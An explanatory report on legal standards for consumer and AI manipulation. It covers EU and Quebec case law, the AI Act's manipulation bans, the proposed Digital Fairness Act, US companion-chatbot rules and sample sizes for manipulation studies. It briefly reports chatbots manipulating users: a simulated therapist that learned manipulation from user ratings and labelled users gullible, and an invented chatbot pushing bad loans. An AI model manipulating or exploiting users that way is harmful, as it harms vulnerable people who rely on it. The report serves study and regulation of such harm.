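Canada's Supreme Court chose a more trusting consumer as its standard. In 1999 the publisher of *Time* magazine sent Jean-Marc Richard of Quebec a letter announcing in large capitals that he had won US$833,337. Smaller print made the prize conditional on his having the winning entry, which he did not have. He subscribed to the magazine, waited for his cheque and eventually sued.

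The trial judge found for Richard, but Quebec's Court of Appeal reversed the decision because it thought a consumer of average intelligence, scepticism and curiosity would not have believed the letter. In *Richard v. Time Inc.* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected that standard. Quebec's Consumer Protection Act is partly meant to protect vulnerable people from certain kinds of advertising, so the court held that the average consumer under the act is "credulous and inexperienced", which is very different from the average consumer in EU law. Quebec's average consumer trusts merchants and goes by the general impression of an advertisement, paying no more than ordinary attention to what is in plain view.

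The Court also limited this standard by assuming that a credulous consumer can still understand the literal meaning of words, provided that the layout does not obscure it. But such a person would have come away from this letter thinking that Richard had won, and the Court awarded him $1,000 in compensation and $15,000 in punitive damages. The two courts applied the same law to the same letter but reached opposite results because one imagined a sceptical reader and the other a trusting one.

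## How does European consumer law treat average and vulnerable consumers?

European Union law judges most selling practices by their likely effect on an imagined average consumer. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, or if a practice foreseeably affects only an especially vulnerable group, courts consider the average member of that group instead. The most credulous people get no special protection unless they belong to such a group. Consumer organisations and many academics think this scheme works badly online, where a company can reach anyone at a weak moment. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a wider definition of vulnerability, but the proposal is not yet law.

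### From eggs to a general rule

The average consumer became the general standard through a case about egg marketing. The German company Gut Springenheide sold "six-grain" eggs, although the six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed, and put a slip in the boxes praising the feed's effect on the eggs. A German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whose expectations mattered. In 1998 the Court answered that judges should consider the presumed expectations of an average consumer who is reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect. It thought judges could usually work out those expectations for themselves. If they had particular difficulty, they could order a survey or an expert report, and national law would determine what percentage of misled consumers justified a ban.

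The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) extended this standard to business practices in general. Under the directive, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (roughly, the skill and care expected of an honest trader) and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to make a decision they would not have made otherwise.

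A chatbot experiment with a control group can show the changed decisions but not, by itself, the impairment.

Whose behaviour matters depends on the practice:

| Kind of practice | Whose reaction counts |
|---|---|
| Reaches or addresses consumers in general | The average consumer |
| Directed at a particular group, such as children | The average member of that group |
| Likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, in a way the trader could reasonably foresee | The average member of that group |

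The rule on vulnerable groups, Article 5(3), covers people who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". It applies even if the trader did not target them, whereas the American Deception Statement is unclear on this point. The rule is limited to practices that distort the behaviour "only" of such a group, but this limit matters less than it seems, because the general test already covers practices that also distort the average consumer's behaviour.

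The requirement that the group be clearly identifiable is more of an obstacle. In the invented example of the chatbot that pushed bad loans, the 49,000 vulnerable users might qualify if they shared a trait such as old age and the company could have foreseen the effect. The 1,000 highly susceptible users probably would not, since nothing distinguished them except how strongly they reacted. The company's position would be weaker if its system could pick them out. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist had notes that described some users as gullible, and a company with such notes could hardly argue that the group was unidentifiable.

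The directive is also limited to practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. It would cover a chatbot that pushes loans for a lender, or one that plays on a subscriber's guilt to stop them cancelling, but not one that changes how somebody votes.

### An imagined consumer instead of a statistic

The European Parliament and Council state in the directive's recitals that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". National judges must use their own judgement to decide how the average consumer would typically react, taking into account social, cultural and linguistic factors. A survey or an experiment can help them, but no set percentage decides the case.

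This can help consumers because authorities can stop a practice without waiting for a study or proving that anyone lost money or that the trader meant harm. The reference to culture also lets courts in different countries reach different conclusions about how consumers would react, which seems sensible given how much Akbulut and colleagues' results varied between countries.

The disadvantage is that a company can't easily tell in advance whether it will pass, since two judges could draw opposite conclusions from the same trial. National courts have had to define the standard case by case. *The National Lives of EU Consumer Standards*, by Esposito, Grochowski and colleagues, compares how they did so in 19 jurisdictions and finds that courts also created an "above-average consumer".

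The directive blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, so nobody has to consider how a hypothetical consumer would respond. These include direct appeals to children to buy something, which a trader cannot defend by arguing that most children would have ignored them. This is close to judging an AI system by its conduct alone, except that lawmakers probably had some idea of who would be harmed when they wrote the list.

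The directive also addresses temporary weakness, separately from its rule on vulnerable groups. When authorities decide whether a trader has used harassment, coercion or undue influence, they must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. An undertaker who pressed an expensive coffin on a newly widowed customer might be an example. But the legal test for an aggressive practice still refers to the average consumer's freedom of choice.

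### The loan and the insurance policy

In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice considered how closely the average consumer should resemble real people. The Italian lender Compass Banca had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. According to *Who is the average consumer?* (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2024), this gave customers the impression that they couldn't get the loan without the insurance. Compass Banca maintained that it had made clear the insurance was optional. Italy's consumer authority asked the lender to leave seven days between signing the two contracts. When Compass Banca didn't comply, the authority found the practice aggressive and therefore unfair.

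The case reached Italy's Council of State, which asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer was still *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational decision-maker of economic theory, or whether the definition should take account of bounded rationality. According to that theory, people have limited time, information and mental capacity, so they make predictable mistakes, such as being swayed by how a choice is presented (framing).

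The Court avoided both academic terms but moved some way towards the second. It held that a "reasonably well-informed" consumer knows what any consumer can be presumed to know, which does not include the details of the particular deal. A trader who leaves out important information therefore can't argue that an informed consumer would already have known it. The Court also held that a "reasonably observant and circumspect" consumer may be subject to cognitive biases. It cited earlier cases in which it had accepted that average consumers can misperceive information, pay less attention to some products than to others, and fail to understand technical details.

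The Court requires it to be "duly established" that a practice, in its particular circumstances, would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably careful person. A risk of bias is not enough, so a regulator could not simply cite a textbook on framing effects. The Court did not prescribe a method, but a randomised experiment using the trader's actual offer would presumably be good evidence. According to the commentary on the case, the Court set a high bar for arguments from behavioural science.

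The other limit, which the Court stressed, is that a practice contrary to professional diligence is still not banned if it would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer" (Luzak, 2025, *European “consumer” notion*). This is hard to reconcile with Article 5(3), which lists credulity among the causes of vulnerability. The most likely explanation is that credulity counts when it is typical of a group the trader could have recognised, such as people who had already fallen for several prize-draw scams, but not when it is found in scattered individuals. Even then, courts would consider the group's average member, not its most credulous one.

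The Court did not find that selling the two products together was always unfair. It held that framing does not in itself involve the pressure that makes a practice aggressive. The offer could still be misleading if customers wrongly thought they needed the insurance, which the Court left for the national courts to decide. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the judgment, adds that an authority that has found a practice unfair may require a cooling-off period, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

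The Court mentioned that people who apply for a loan are normally in need, that the contracts in this offer were complex and that customers had little time. These remarks may matter more to AI evaluators than those on cognitive bias, because they suggest that the average consumer of a loan is short of money. Even if the participants in Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiments resembled the general public, they would be a poor substitute for people who urgently need to borrow.

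The commentary describes two reactions to the judgment. Some lawyers saw nothing new in it, since the Court had never described the average consumer as perfectly rational, while others could celebrate it as a victory for behavioural economics. The first view seems more accurate about the legal test, which did not change. But a consumer authority can now bring evidence of bias without first having to argue that the law allows it. The commentary also warns against treating the matter as purely empirical. When judges decide how careful a consumer should be, they are deciding how much protection people deserve, which experiments cannot settle.

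### Is everyone vulnerable online?

A more basic criticism is that the law should not separate vulnerable consumers from average ones in digital markets. Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, and her colleagues developed this argument under the name "digital vulnerability". In their view, everyone is potentially vulnerable online because companies design the environment where people make choices, collect data on how they behave there, and can keep adjusting the design until it works. They argue that vulnerability comes from the relationship between the company and the consumer and need not reflect any weakness in the consumer.

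Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign-group network European Digital Rights (EDRi), makes a similar point about circumstances in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). She argues that money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies infer such weaknesses from people's behaviour. Someone who is exhausted late at night may be sceptical the next morning. Such people would be hard to describe as a clearly identifiable group under Article 5(3), and they have no infirmity.

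The Commission found some of the same problems in its 2024 Fitness Check, a review of consumer law. According to Mondaq's *Digital Fairness Act*, the Commission found a growing mismatch between the legal standard of the average consumer and how people behave online, where they are less attentive than the standard implies and understand little about the algorithms involved. It also noted recurring criticism that the definition of vulnerable consumers was too narrow and rigid.

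Reformers disagree about what to change. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from BEUC, the main European federation of consumer organisations, recommends a new definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. According to Conventus Law, the Dutch consumer authority, the ACM, suggested writing into the law that consumers "have limited time and cognitive bandwidth" and often rely on mental shortcuts. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, focus on the trader and want exploiting digital vulnerability to count as a breach of professional diligence. Under the present directive, this would satisfy only half of the test. An authority would still have to show that the practice was likely to distort consumers' behaviour, and so would still have to decide which consumers to consider.

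The experiments with warnings about chatbots support the critics' view that susceptibility depends on the situation. The small gains from personalisation give less support to the idea that companies can find and exploit each person's weaknesses. However, a company that knows when its users are awake, anxious or behind on their bills has much more useful information than the models in those experiments had.

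Calling all consumers vulnerable also creates a conceptual problem, because the word no longer identifies the people who need more protection than others. Someone in a psychotic episode and someone who is tired would both count, though the first could be harmed far more. The idea that everyone is vulnerable is a better argument for raising protection for all consumers than for abolishing the special rule for vulnerable groups.

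Industry groups object mainly that new definitions would be unpredictable. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, told the Commission that redefining the average consumer would create "vague standards" and upset settled principles. It also opposed making companies prove that their practices are fair, which it expected would make them over-comply defensively. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, argues that the EU already protects children and restricts the use of sensitive data, so new categories of vulnerability would overlap with existing ones and add to legal uncertainty.

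These groups have an obvious interest in the outcome, but the complaint about vagueness has some force. A judge could accept that people have limited time and rely on mental shortcuts, and still not know whether a particular countdown timer was unfair. But "reasonably circumspect" is no more precise. It is predictable only because courts have applied it for more than 25 years, and a new definition would presumably become clearer in the same way, after some years of litigation.

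*Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, takes a middle position. It recommends keeping the average consumer as the standard and adding recent case law, including *Compass Banca*, to the recitals. This would add little burden for companies, which already have to follow the judgments, but it would help courts that still assume consumers are perfectly rational. Apple, Snapchat, Temu and TikTok are among the CERRE member organisations named as involved in the project, though the authors take sole responsibility for the views.

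### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The act would replace the 2005 directive for both online and offline business. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every member state, whereas each country has to turn a directive into national law. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, so any part of the proposal may change.

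According to the explanatory memorandum of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act carries over the substance of the old directive, including the general prohibition on unfair practices, which includes the average consumer test. The Commission therefore seems to have preferred continuity to the fundamental change that BEUC and the ACM wanted. BEUC nonetheless welcomed the plan, mostly because of its specific bans, in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), released the day before the plan's publication.

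The definition of vulnerability would change more. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares the old and new wording of Article 5(3):

| Cause of vulnerability | 2005 directive | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Mental or physical infirmity | Disability |
| Age | Yes | Yes |
| Credulity | Yes | Yes |
| Circumstances | Not listed | Any specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement |

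The Commission took the last entry from the old rules on aggressive practices, where authorities considered it as only one factor. Moving it to Article 5(3) would let courts use consumers' circumstances to decide whose reaction counts. A court could then judge a loan offer by its effect on the average person who has just lost a job, whatever that person's age or health.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that vulnerability can arise from personal circumstances rather than categories such as age and disability. This reading is slightly generous, because the proposal keeps those categories and adds circumstances to them. The circumstances also have to be grave. Bereavement or sudden unemployment would probably qualify, but ordinary tiredness, boredom or mild loneliness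 might not, and these are among the conditions that most worry critics of the old law. If the final text still requires a clearly identifiable group, courts will also have to decide whether people going through similar temporary difficulties count as one.

Other parts of the proposal depend less on choosing a population. It would blacklist ten deceptive designs, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. Article 10 would more broadly ban any trader from using online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", but an authority would again need some idea of which consumers the design was likely to manipulate.

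The proposal would also confirm that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision. This could matter for companion chatbots, whose makers may profit from longer conversations even if the user buys nothing. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI, but mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves people to protect themselves. The Commission considered turning the features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. An off switch helps people who notice the problem and look for the setting, as the average consumer might, but does little for those whose use is already compulsive.

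### No duty to find out who is vulnerable

Two articles on personalisation show how hard it is to protect people whom a company hasn't identified. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses especially sensitive data, such as health or religion. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm when the trader knows with the same certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, neither article would oblige traders to process additional personal data to find out.

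According to the same analysis, the Commission had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in its impact assessment, but Article 12 does not contain one. For example, EU privacy law does not class debt as sensitive data, so Article 12 would not stop a lender from profiling adults to find those in debt and advertising expensive loans to them. To act against the lender, an authority would have to rely on the general rules, including the new Article 5(3).

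The Commission had a good reason not to require companies to collect more data. To identify its depressed users, a company would have to assess every user's mental health, and it would probably flag many people wrongly. But a rule that depends on what a company knows also gives companies a reason not to find out. OpenAI estimates which ChatGPT users are under 18, so it might know with reasonable certainty that some of them are minors. A competitor that made no such estimate could more easily say it didn't know.

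The older idea of foreseeability partly avoids this problem, because a company can foresee an effect on a group without knowing which customers belong to it. For example, a lender knows that some applicants are desperate, and could test an offer on volunteers with money troubles without profiling its customers.

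## Whom do the rules written for AI protect?

The EU's AI Act protects people in general from manipulative AI, with separate protections for those who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. The European Commission's guidance starts from an average member of the affected group, but lets authorities consider specific individuals where the average isn't a useful guide. A voluntary code for the most advanced models focuses on large populations and powerful decision-makers. American rules on companion chatbots mostly protect minors and users who mention suicide. None of these rules specifies whom a company should recruit for a manipulation study.

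### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act lists banned practices, and its two bans on manipulation have applied since February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulative techniques, applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

- Someone puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
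- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort the behaviour of a person or group, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The changed behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition closely resembles the test in the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. But the AI Act covers everyone, not only consumers, so it could apply to a chatbot that encourages self-harm without selling anything. It also requires significant harm, which the directive does not.

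The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these conditions. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. In the Commission's view, the prohibition can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. A system may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because people rate manipulative replies highly, much as Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist did. A provider that has taken appropriate precautions is not responsible for incidental manipulation.

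The Commission partly adopts the average-consumer standard, on the grounds that the AI Act is meant to complement the directive. When a system affects a group, authorities should ask whether it is likely to impair the decisions of an "average" individual within the targeted group. If that perspective is difficult to assess or ineffective, they may consider specific individuals instead, for example when manipulation is highly personalised or harms particular vulnerable groups. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* similarly notes that the average-consumer standard may be unhelpful when a system tailors its messages to each person.

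This exception could be very broad for chatbots, since almost every conversation is tailored to some extent. However, the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. It does not explain how much personalisation is needed for the exception to apply, or who the "targeted group" is when a general-purpose chatbot targets nobody in particular.

One of the Commission's examples comes close to judging a system by its most susceptible users. A well-being chatbot, which its provider meant to be helpful, exploits individual vulnerabilities and encourages people to exercise without rest or water. The average user might ignore this advice. The Commission thinks the ban applies anyway if "certain users" can reasonably be expected to follow it and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack, and the provider has not taken appropriate precautions. The ban can apply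 before anyone is hurt. Authorities can rely on scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life effects, so both experiments and usage data could serve as evidence.

Providers are not responsible for outside events they could not reasonably foresee. The Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed for personal reasons unknown to the provider. This excuse would presumably be weaker if the user had told the chatbot those reasons.

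Vulnerability also affects how the Commission judges harm. An injury or loss that would be minor for most people may count as significant for children, older people or people with disabilities. The guidelines therefore account for people who are harmed more by the same influence, as well as people who are easier to influence.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The exploitation must again aim to distort behaviour or have that effect, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban does not require a particular technique or an appreciable impairment of the ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that the listed vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. Not having to show impairment would make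 an evaluator's work easier, because a controlled experiment alone can't show it.

| Ground | People the Commission includes | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Everyone under 18, and older people | The focus for older people is on reduced cognitive capacity and difficulty with complex technology |
| Disability | People with long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments | A system that is merely inaccessible to them does not exploit them |
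| Social or economic situation | People in extreme poverty, ethnic and religious minorities, migrants and refugees | Temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count, but loneliness does not |

The Commission doesn't separately explain whose reaction counts within these groups. But it wants authorities to interpret shared concepts the same way under both bans, so they would probably start with an average older person or an average child, and consider specific individuals where that doesn't work.

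The Commission's clearest examples of exploitation involve targeting, such as a system that directs advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes. A system that affects poor people worse because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. But its provider does exploit them if it knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause significant harm, and does nothing. As with the proposed Digital Fairness Act, a company may therefore prefer not to know, and might, for example, not break down its test results by income.

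### People outside the listed groups

The list leaves out some of the people researchers worry about most. It excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, and it doesn't mention credulity, which the 2005 directive includes. Someone in a first episode of psychosis, as most patients in the Vanderbilt review were, may not qualify as disabled, since the Commission defines disability by long-term impairments.

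These people still have some protection. The European Commission states that a purposefully manipulative practice that exploits other vulnerabilities may fall under the ban on manipulative techniques. An authority would then have to prove both the technique and the impairment. In the invented example of the chatbot that pushed bad loans, Article 5(1)(b) might protect the 49,000 vulnerable users if heavy debt made them vulnerable. The 1,000 highly susceptible users, who had no trait in common, could rely only on Article 5(1)(a). If the chatbot had persuaded them with honest reasons, they would probably have no claim under either provision.

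Whether a companion app counts as manipulative can depend on who uses it. The Commission's examples of manipulation include an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. Its examples of lawful systems include a human-like companion that people find more engaging but is not likely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. The same design might fit the lawful example when tested on contented adults and the unlawful one when tested on isolated teenagers.

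The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that both bans set a high threshold and involve some highly subjective judgements. That seems right. Until there are some decisions, it will remain hard to say how high the threshold is.

### Enforcement and amendments

Those decisions may take a while, and none seem to have been published yet on either manipulation ban. Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In May 2026, the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reviewed the list of banned practices for the first time. Most of the member states consulted saw no need for changes, largely because they had little experience of the bans in practice.

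National authorities will handle most of the enforcement. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes researchers' concern that this decentralised system could lead to uneven enforcement. The guidelines add to that risk because two authorities could imagine different average individuals and reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

In July 2026, EU legislators amended Article 5 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), adding bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate material of people who have not consented. The new bans took effect on 2 December, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, so the manipulation bans remain.

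To enforce the new bans, authorities look at what a system produces, whether the people depicted consented and what safeguards the provider put in place. They do not have to consider how an average viewer would respond, so the bans do not need a reference population. A rule like this is harder to write for manipulation, because the same sentence may comfort one user and manipulate another.

### The code for the most advanced models

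The AI Act also requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", roughly the risks of large-scale harm from such models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate these companies, order corrections and fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

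The code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model would not normally be among them.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. It defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model helps someone strategically distort the beliefs or behavior of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A campaign that moved millions of voters by a percentage point or deceived a finance minister could qualify. A chatbot that talked a few hundred isolated people out of taking their medication probably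 would not.

A company might still have to consider those few hundred people, because signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health. But the company would first have to conclude that the problem was systemic.

The code, by Samwald and colleagues, does not specify which populations to test. It requires rigorous evaluations, which companies can demonstrate with large enough samples and adequate statistical power, among other things. It also requires external validity, which it defines as how well the results stand in for the *model's* behaviour outside the test. That definition suits a test of whether a model can help design a weapon, but the result of a manipulation study also depends on the participants. They could be quite unlike the model's users even if the model behaved exactly as it does in real use. A company could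 apparently meet the requirement by using crowd-workers if it documented how the test differed from real conditions.

The code mentions vulnerable groups only once, in a list of eight suggested ways to gather background information. One suggestion is to use interviews, surveys or other participatory research to study how models affect people, "including vulnerable groups", but companies may choose other methods from the list.

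Samwald and colleagues also let companies skip independent external evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant simple benchmarks, and the company must have no reason to expect a materially greater risk. Like Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro with earlier models, this test could miss a problem that the old and new models share.

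The rules give more weight to individuals once a model is on the market. A company must report a death to the authorities within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in causing it, directly or indirectly. For serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, the limit is 15 days. The report must identify the victim or affected group. Harm to a single unusually susceptible user can therefore trigger an investigation, even though the company had no duty to include anyone like that user in its tests.

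### Companion chatbots in California and New York

American states have taken a narrower approach, imposing specific duties on companies that run companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, uses a different population for each duty. If a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the company must clearly disclose that it is not. For all users, the company must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

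People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, without having to show that the chatbot manipulated them. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting, but legislators removed that part. The law therefore singles out people who may be easy to manipulate, but it mostly regulates things other than manipulation.

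Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, Assembly Bill 1064, in October 2025. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this could amount to a total ban for minors, and almost any chatbot might eventually give some child a harmful reply. American courts had a similar worry about protecting the most gullible consumer.

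New York's law, in force since November 2025, does not distinguish users by age. Companies must tell all users that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours in a long conversation. They must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

At the federal level, the FTC has used its general powers to investigate AI companies. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character.AI's parent company to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they measure, test for and monitor harmful effects on children and teenagers. The FTC can conduct such a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The answers could be valuable because there is little public evidence on how easily chatbots influence minors.

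The FTC's 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is less clearly meant to protect one group. In October, the agency confirmed subpoenaing both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). These topics could concern all users, or only those harmed in an incident.

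If the investigation led to a deception case, the FTC would apply its reasonable consumer standard, or consider an ordinary member of a targeted group. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC gave the example of sellers who exercise undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as cancer patients offered fraudulent cures. An unfairness case does not require a false statement, so it may fit a chatbot that plays on guilt or loneliness better than a deception case would.

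### What an evaluator would have to show

| Rule | Whose reaction or situation counts | What an evaluator would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulative techniques | The average member of the affected group, or specific individuals | A banned technique, impaired decisions and likely significant harm |
| AI Act, exploiting vulnerabilities | Probably the average member of a listed group, or specific individuals | Use of the vulnerability, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm |
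| Code of practice | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | How likely and how severe the harm is |
| California, disclosure | A reasonable person | Whether that person would mistake the chatbot for a human |
| California, other duties | Users who express suicidal thoughts, and known minors | Whether the company has the required safeguards |
| FTC, deception | A reasonable consumer, or an ordinary member of a targeted group | A misleading claim or practice that is likely to affect decisions |
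| FTC, unfairness | Consumers who could not reasonably avoid the injury | Substantial injury that the benefits do not outweigh |

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues would be most useful under the code, because an average effect can be multiplied by the size of an audience. They would be only partial evidence under the AI Act's bans, because they show that a model changed some decisions, but the researchers deliberately kept the stakes low. An authority would need other evidence of significant harm. For the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, it would also need results for one of the listed groups, which Akbulut and colleagues do not report. California's rules on suicidal users hardly require an experiment on people. An evaluator could send the chatbot messages expressing suicidal thoughts and check whether it refers the sender to a crisis service.

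Even if a company followed the code and correctly found that its model posed little risk of manipulating large populations, an authority could still find that the model violated Article 5 by exploiting people in debt. The code helps companies comply with the duties on general-purpose models, not with Article 5.

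## How can a study measure effects on small or vulnerable groups?

Researchers can measure a model's effect on a small group if they can identify its members, recruit enough of them and test them without harming them. This is feasible for older people or people in debt, as long as the stakes are low. It is much harder for people in crisis, and probably impossible for people who have nothing in common except that they are easy to influence. Researchers therefore also rely on substitutes, mainly simulated users, clinicians' judgements and records of real conversations. These are better evidence of how a chatbot treats vulnerable people than of how much it changes what they believe or do.

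### Averages for everyone, for one group and for real users

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as taking the bad loan in the invented example, the basic quantities are easy to calculate:

average effect = share who take the loan with the model − share who take it without the model

subgroup effect = the same difference, calculated only within one group

reweighted average = the sum, over all groups, of (share of real users × subgroup effect)

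The reweighted average weights each group by its share of the user base, so researchers can recruit as many people as they need from a small group and correct for it afterwards. Suppose they recruited equal numbers of ordinary, vulnerable and highly susceptible users. The raw average effect would be (1 + 5 + 40) / 3 = 15.3 percentage points. Reweighting gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.049 × 5 + 0.001 × 40 = 1.235 points, the correct figure for all users.

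Reweighting can't show how a group responds if the study didn't include that group. If a study excludes people with depression, the researchers have to leave them out of the average or assume they react like everybody else. Reweighting also assumes the participants resemble the rest of their group. A 75-year-old who takes part in online studies is probably more used to computers than most people of that age. Reweighting also requires knowing who uses the product, and outside evaluators often don't have that information.

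### How many participants a study needs

The necessary sample depends on the size of the effect and on how much outcomes vary. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula. For a yes-or-no outcome it becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm of the experiment (one uses the model, the other doesn't), and p₁ and p₂ are the shares who take the loan in each. The constant 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. The constant 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that does exist.

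In the example, a study of all users needs n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11235 × 0.88765) / 0.01235², or about 9,750 people per arm. The table also gives the results for the other groups. The screening figures assume that recruiters approach users at random and can recognise members of the group.

| Group | Share taking the loan without and with the model | People needed per arm | Users to screen for both arms | Expected number in a random sample of 10,101 |
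|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10% and 11.235% | 9,750 | No screening | 10,101 |
| Vulnerable | 10% and 15% | 680 | 28,000 | 495 |
| Highly susceptible | 10% and 50% | 17 | 34,000 | 10 |

The formula divides by the square of the effect, so a study needs few participants to detect a large effect. Testing the highly susceptible would take only 34 people, 17 per arm, but they make up one user in a thousand, so recruiters would have to screen about 34,000 people. The figure of 17 is rough. Gan treats the approximation behind the formula as appropriate from about 30 people per group, and a slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 20 per arm.

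A random sample as large as the one in Akbulut and colleagues' study would contain about ten highly susceptible people. With five in each arm, the estimate of the 40-point effect on them would have a margin of error of about 50 points. The sample would also contain 495 vulnerable people, but splitting them evenly between the arms would give the study only about a 40% chance of detecting the 5-point effect on them. Real groups can be smaller than either of these. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, the sample would contain about seven of them, and filling two arms of 680 would require screening 1.9 million people.

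These samples are only large enough to detect that there is some effect. A regulator with a limit of 2 percentage points has to know which side of the limit the effect is on, and this takes more people. Showing that the effect on the vulnerable group exceeds the limit would take about 1,900 people per arm. Showing that the effect on all users is below it would take about 25,400 per arm, because that effect, 1.235 points, is so close to the limit. Showing that the model affects vulnerable users more than ordinary ones would take about 2,000 people in each arm of each group, or 8,000 altogether. A smaller study that finds no significant difference between groups is weak evidence that they react alike.

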